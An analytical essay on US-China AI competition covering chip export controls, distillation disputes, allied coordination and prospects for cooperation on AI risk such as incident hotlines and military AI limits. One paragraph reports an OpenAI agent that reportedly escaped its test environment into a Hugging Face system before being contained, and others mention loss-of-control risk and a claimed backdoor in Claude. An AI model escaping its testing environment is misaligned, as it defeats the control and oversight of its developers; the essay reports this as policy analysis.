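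The gap between the two countries' best models is much smaller than the gap in chips. A joint November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites a test by an American AI developer. The test showed that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company on the Entity List, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which its American maker had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. The committees' chairs conclude that the United States can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. This result does not establish the gap in other fields, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that chip controls keep Chinese developers years behind.

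DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, roughly matched leading American models. The CSIS writers take this as a sign that clever engineering can make up for scarce compute. FDD replies that DeepSeek's main models relied on Nvidia chips from before the controls or on chips rented abroad. Both explanations may be true, and the November 2026 rule will make renting chips abroad harder.

A third explanation is distillation, which means training a model on a strong model's answers to large numbers of questions. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory about it in September 2026. The advisory accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three others of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026). The House chairs add that major Chinese developers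 used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect the answers.

Developers everywhere use distillation, and it is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models this way. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters (2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended it in talks that July as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Evidence that the companies obtained answers through fraudulent accounts can't settle that disagreement, because it doesn't show how much those answers improved their models.

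Chip controls do little to stop distillation directly, since only text has to cross the border. If distillation matters as much as the US official believes, Chinese companies still depend on a stronger American model to learn from and may find it hard to pull ahead. But an American lead is worth less if competitors can copy much of it within months. The controls have very probably reduced the number of models Chinese companies can train and the number of users they can serve. How much they have delayed China's best models is far less certain, because nobody can observe how those models would have developed without controls.

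### How far allies cooperate

Allies matter most for chipmaking equipment, where controls also have the best chance of working. The CSIS writers point out that chips are small and easy to hide, whereas the machines are heavy, come in small numbers and need expert installation and maintenance. The clearest success is the control of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Feith says American coordination with the Netherlands since 2019 has kept China from making the most advanced chips at scale.

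Cooperation is weaker on other equipment. Japan and the Netherlands have their own controls, which Washington accepted as comparable in December 2024. But Feith testified in June 2026 that Dutch and Japanese suppliers were still selling China the tools, parts and servicing it needs to expand production, and that American negotiations with the allies had not produced results. American companies were also selling to China, partly from factories outside the United States.

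Feith supports the MATCH Act, a bill that would press the allies to align their rules with America's. If they refused, Washington could apply the foreign direct product rule to their machines, as it did to TSMC's chips for Huawei. A coalition that needs this threat is less united than Zhao's layered "chip alliance" might suggest. For lithography, though, Zhu and Ling go too far in predicting that allies lack the motivation to join a coalition against China, since Dutch restrictions have lasted for years.

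The State Department also launched a broader coalition, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to coordinate supply chains for minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. Japan, South Korea and Singapore were among the first to sign its declaration, which sets out shared aims but does not oblige members to copy American export controls. The November 2026 rule covers Singapore despite its membership, along with Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It requires licences to send advanced AI chips to these countries, with an exception for certain American-owned buyers, because BIS fears that chips sent there will end up in China.

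### An AI ecosystem without China

CICIR expected Washington to spread American AI abroad while keeping Chinese AI from spreading, and some American policy fits that description. The Commerce Department invited export packages in March 2026. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

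Chinese models have also spread within the United States. The House chairs' investigation examined the home-rental company Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of them summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs on each of 25 families of Chinese models it had deployed.

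Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything for these open-weight models, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely American companies use Chinese AI. Airbnb has also used Chinese models with American servers, which does not fit a simple division into American and Chinese ecosystems.

The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner accuse Beijing of much the same strategy that CICIR attributes to Washington. They say China offers cheap models to make other countries dependent on its technology. They compare the models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The evidence of dependence on AI models is weaker so far. DoorDash estimated that it might need six months to replace one Chinese model, but only because that model was embedded in a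 larger system.

The chairs want the government to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open-weight alternatives. Smalley (2026) covered these recommendations for The Record in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. If Congress acted on them, part of CICIR's prediction would come true inside the United States. China might also limit the spread of its own models. According to the House report, some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

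## Whether technology rivalry prevents cooperation on AI risk

Advanced AI could harm Americans and Chinese alike, for example if a model escaped its developer's control or helped a small group make a biological weapon. Neither government can fully protect its people from a failure in the other country. Analysts disagree about whether the two governments can cooperate on these dangers while the United States restricts exports of the chips Chinese developers need.

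### Three views of controls and cooperation

In February 2025, a month after the AI Diffusion Rule, former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying wrote in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* that American efforts to block China's technological progress were "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation" (Fu, 2025). She counts geopolitical interference as a safety concern, alongside harm from today's applications and the risks of future systems. She recalls telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that if the two countries stayed at odds and used advanced AI against each other, the machines would be more likely to gain the upper hand.

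Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, think China and the US can discuss shared dangers while they compete. In essays for the centre's report, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao argues that some risks are too large for any country to handle alone, and Sun wants the two countries to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" and begin with less sensitive subjects. But in a later Foreign Policy article, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) concedes part of Fu's argument. Xiao says that official talks probably need a minimum of mutual confidence, and that it would help if governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue.

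Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue of Tongji University also favour cooperation alongside competition, but in October 2025 they thought the two governments would find it extremely hard to reach agreement under Trump. They put more hope in universities and companies, because Harvard, Tsinghua and Microsoft Research had kept working together through the tensions of Trump's first term.

American officials have treated the controls as separate from cooperation on AI risk. Before the first official AI talks, in May 2024, a senior Biden administration official told reporters that US technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation". Scott Bessent, Trump's Treasury secretary, leads the American side in the current talks. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that competition would not affect an agreement on military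 AI, and that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

If Bessent is right about the lead, the United States needs Chinese help less, at least against cyberattacks. He did not say that the lead makes Beijing readier to agree, but Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, made a version of that argument in the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that democracies use chip controls to help gain a clear advantage, then offer to share AI's benefits until their adversaries found it better to accept the same bargain. A country that is far behind could instead refuse any limit that would make its inferiority permanent.

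Tang Lan's known signed work predates this debate. It comes closest in the 2016 chapter with Segal, where the two advised that neither government should cancel talks to show displeasure. Their advice resembles Xiao and Sun's view, but it concerned cyberspace.

### The record from 2024 to 2026

The Geneva talks of May 2024 took place while the October 2022 chip controls and their 2023 extension were in force. Sun writes in the Tsinghua report that the talks covered global governance and the risks of AI technologies. China's foreign ministry said afterwards that its delegation had also objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. However, Beijing did not make relief from the controls a condition for attending.

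That November, Xi and Biden agreed that nuclear weapons should remain under human control. The following month, Washington tightened its chip controls again. The nuclear agreement is the first good evidence against the idea that chip controls rule out any agreement on AI risk, though it required little of either side, since neither was proposing to let a machine launch nuclear weapons.

The governments then held no official AI talks for more than two years. The controls may have contributed, because Washington was still adding to them in September 2025, when it issued the Affiliates Rule that it suspended two months later. But Trump had also replaced Biden as president. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety, and Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that worrying too much about safety would not win the future of AI. Lu and Cai take both as signs that competition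 now came before safety. An administration with that priority had little reason to discuss AI safety with China, whatever its chip policy. Official talks also did not resume when Washington let H20 sales restart in July 2025, although Trump and Xi endorsed cooperation on AI in general terms when they met in Busan that October.

Unofficial contacts continued throughout. The Tsinghua centre and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, began a track-two dialogue on AI and international security in October 2019, five months after the Huawei listing. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026. They also published three reports on AI terminology, which matter because negotiators can use the same word to mean different things. In the Tsinghua report, Xiao says track-two meetings have discussed loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and biological risks, and that experts on both sides share many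 worries.

Xiao's centre runs one of these dialogues and so has an interest in their reputation, but the dialogues' survival is hard to reconcile with a general collapse of trust. Contacts between individual researchers may have suffered more. Xiao writes in Foreign Policy that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet, and that some need assurance that taking part won't make later travel harder. Lu and Cai also report a marked fall in the share of American AI research with foreign collaborators, but the statistics they cite date from 2024, so they can't establish a decline up to late 2025.

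Trump and Xi agreed to open a government dialogue on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. By then the Commerce Department was approving some H200 exports, so American policy on chip sales was looser than during the Geneva talks. This timing is consistent with Fu's argument that less pressure makes cooperation easier. But Xiao describes the agreement without mentioning any concession on chips in return.

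Relations over AI got worse that summer. After the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, Americans argued about whether Chinese companies had distilled US models, and Bessent suggested sanctioning them. China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism". A Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned internal use of the model. On 31 August Xiao warned that such exchanges could undermine the dialogue before it began. A week later, the US issued its advisory accusing six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation.

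Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng still led about eight hours of talks on trade and AI in New York on 20 September. Bessent had said beforehand that the United States was willing to discuss shared risks (Curi and Caputo, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, 2026). eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that the American side proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. The Chinese account, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI, after several on trade. Because the same officials handled both subjects, the governments could easily have traded a concession on one for a concession on the other, but neither announced such a bargain.

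Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced two agreements on AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced the same two agreements. The governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, though ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) found no major breakthroughs.

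A harder test came in November, when the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres on Monday the 16th. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military action autonomously. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi in more general terms, calling on the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

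This was almost exactly the sequence Xiao had advised against, and the leaders still reached an agreement. Bessent said it had nothing to do with the competition over AI.

But the agreements still have little substance. Earlier in November, Bessent described the incident channel as under construction, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week later nobody had publicly explained who would staff it or what would follow an alert. It is unconfirmed whether the dialogue's November round took place. Export controls clearly did not prevent talks or joint statements of principle. Fu could still be right that distrust will prevent anything more demanding, because neither government has yet had to reveal a secret or give up something it wanted.

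### What rivals could agree on

Cooperation could start most easily with warnings about incidents. If an AI system in one country malfunctioned and broke into networks in the other, the targeted government might have only hours to decide whether the intrusion was deliberate, and if it distrusted its rival it would probably assume that it was. A prompt message from the other government could prevent retaliation. Xiao suggests that relevant agencies begin by naming emergency contacts and later build a fuller crisis system, which would cover unexpected behaviour by advanced models, AI-enabled cyberattacks, large failures in critical infrastructure and newly discovered vulnerabilities.

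To show why such contact matters, Xiao cites an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing into an environment run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An open model from Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu, helped contain it. Z.ai was on the US Entity List, but its model was free to download. Chinese technology thus helped with an American accident without any government channel, so the example supports Xiao's point about shared interests better than it supports the need for a hotline.

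Rivals can accept a warning channel because each decides what to disclose, but that discretion also makes the channel unreliable. A government might stay silent to avoid admitting that a domestic company had lost control of a model, or because its own hackers wanted to use a vulnerability it would otherwise report. Agreeing in advance on which incidents require a warning would help, because staying silent about one of them would then break the agreement.

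Limits on military AI are harder to verify. Sun proposes inviting Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control over nuclear weapons, and perhaps extending it to other strategic weapons. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic, and that experts should instead break nuclear decisions into steps and identify where AI would be too dangerous. A more exact limit would require each side to disclose more about how its forces make decisions, and Sun accepts that neither is likely to be very open about that soon.

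The Shenzhen agreement has a simpler version of the same problem. Bessent's description does not define human involvement, which could mean that an officer studies the evidence before choosing a target or merely presses a button to approve a machine's choice. An outside observer could not easily tell the difference. Lu and Cai argue that when states cannot assess each other's military AI, they assume the worst and mistake defensive systems for offensive ones. Statements of principle can't remove that uncertainty, but they give each side something to cite if the other openly hands such decisions to machines.

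Xiao considers the misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists the most promising area for cooperation. He suggests that the two governments name types of infrastructure that AI-enabled cyber operations should not target, make their systems for labelling AI-generated content compatible, and work together against AI-enabled fraud. But American concern about misuse is partly about Chinese open-weight models, which attackers can download and alter. A common rule against releasing the weights of dangerous models would restrict Chinese developers more, because most of them favour open release. Fu argues that open release helps safety because people can find and fix vulnerabilities sooner. She reports that Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report, worried about misuse but agreed that openness makes problems easier to find. On this issue, the two governments'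 safety policies are hard to separate from their commercial interests.

Shared testing has a similar difficulty, but the governments could avoid much of it by choosing carefully what to share. Xiao proposes a joint technical group that would meet regularly to compare evaluation methods, expectations for pre-release testing and ways of classifying risks. By November 2026 the governments planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). They can compare many procedures without naming a model, including how long to test, who should do the testing and which results should delay a release.

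Test results are more sensitive. A thorough test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks also measures its potential as a weapon, and a detailed test for biological misuse may contain information that would help someone cause harm. Testers with direct access to the other country's models would also collect the same kind of answers that a competitor needs for distillation. An American company that suspects Chinese developers of distillation is unlikely to give Chinese testers free use of an unreleased model.

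Lu and Cai's more modest proposals are compatible safety tests, "red lines" for autonomous weapons and AI-enabled attacks, and a hotline modelled on those of the Cold War. They also recommend joint research in areas such as generative AI and brain-inspired computing, as an "academic bridge" between the two countries. This research has little chance while American controls last, because it would pass on the knowledge those controls are meant to protect. Xiao's suggestions on protecting children and helping workers adapt to AI would reveal almost nothing sensitive and might build goodwill, but they would do little about the most dangerous systems.

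### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also pursued multilateral cooperation. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, together with an action plan on global AI governance addressed to the United Nations, governments and companies. The organisation had launched in Shanghai by August 2026. Lu and Cai present it as part of China's answer to American exclusion, alongside a programme to give developing countries open-source models and training.

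Xiao reports that some people in US policy circles see the organisation as China's response to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition, and think it exists mainly to gather countries around Chinese technology and rules. Lu and Cai's account partly supports this view. They describe the proposed organisation as existing alongside a closed system led by the United States, and want China to use its governance proposals to gain an advantage in setting norms.

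The Chinese reply is that the American system leaves out much of the world, and that developing countries need access to AI and a say in its rules. Lu and Cai say China wants open and verifiable governance that benefits these countries. Fu points to a Chinese-led UN resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus in July 2024 with more than 140 supporters. This support is good evidence of demand for what China offers, but it does not answer the charge about influence, because giving countries something they want is one of the main ways a state gains influence.

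An organisation can serve Chinese interests and still make AI safer. Its value for safety depends mainly on whether it holds Chinese developers to any standard they would not otherwise meet, such as outside testing before a release or prompt reporting of accidents. Training programmes and cheap models would spread the benefits of AI but would not by themselves reduce the risk of a dangerous model escaping control.
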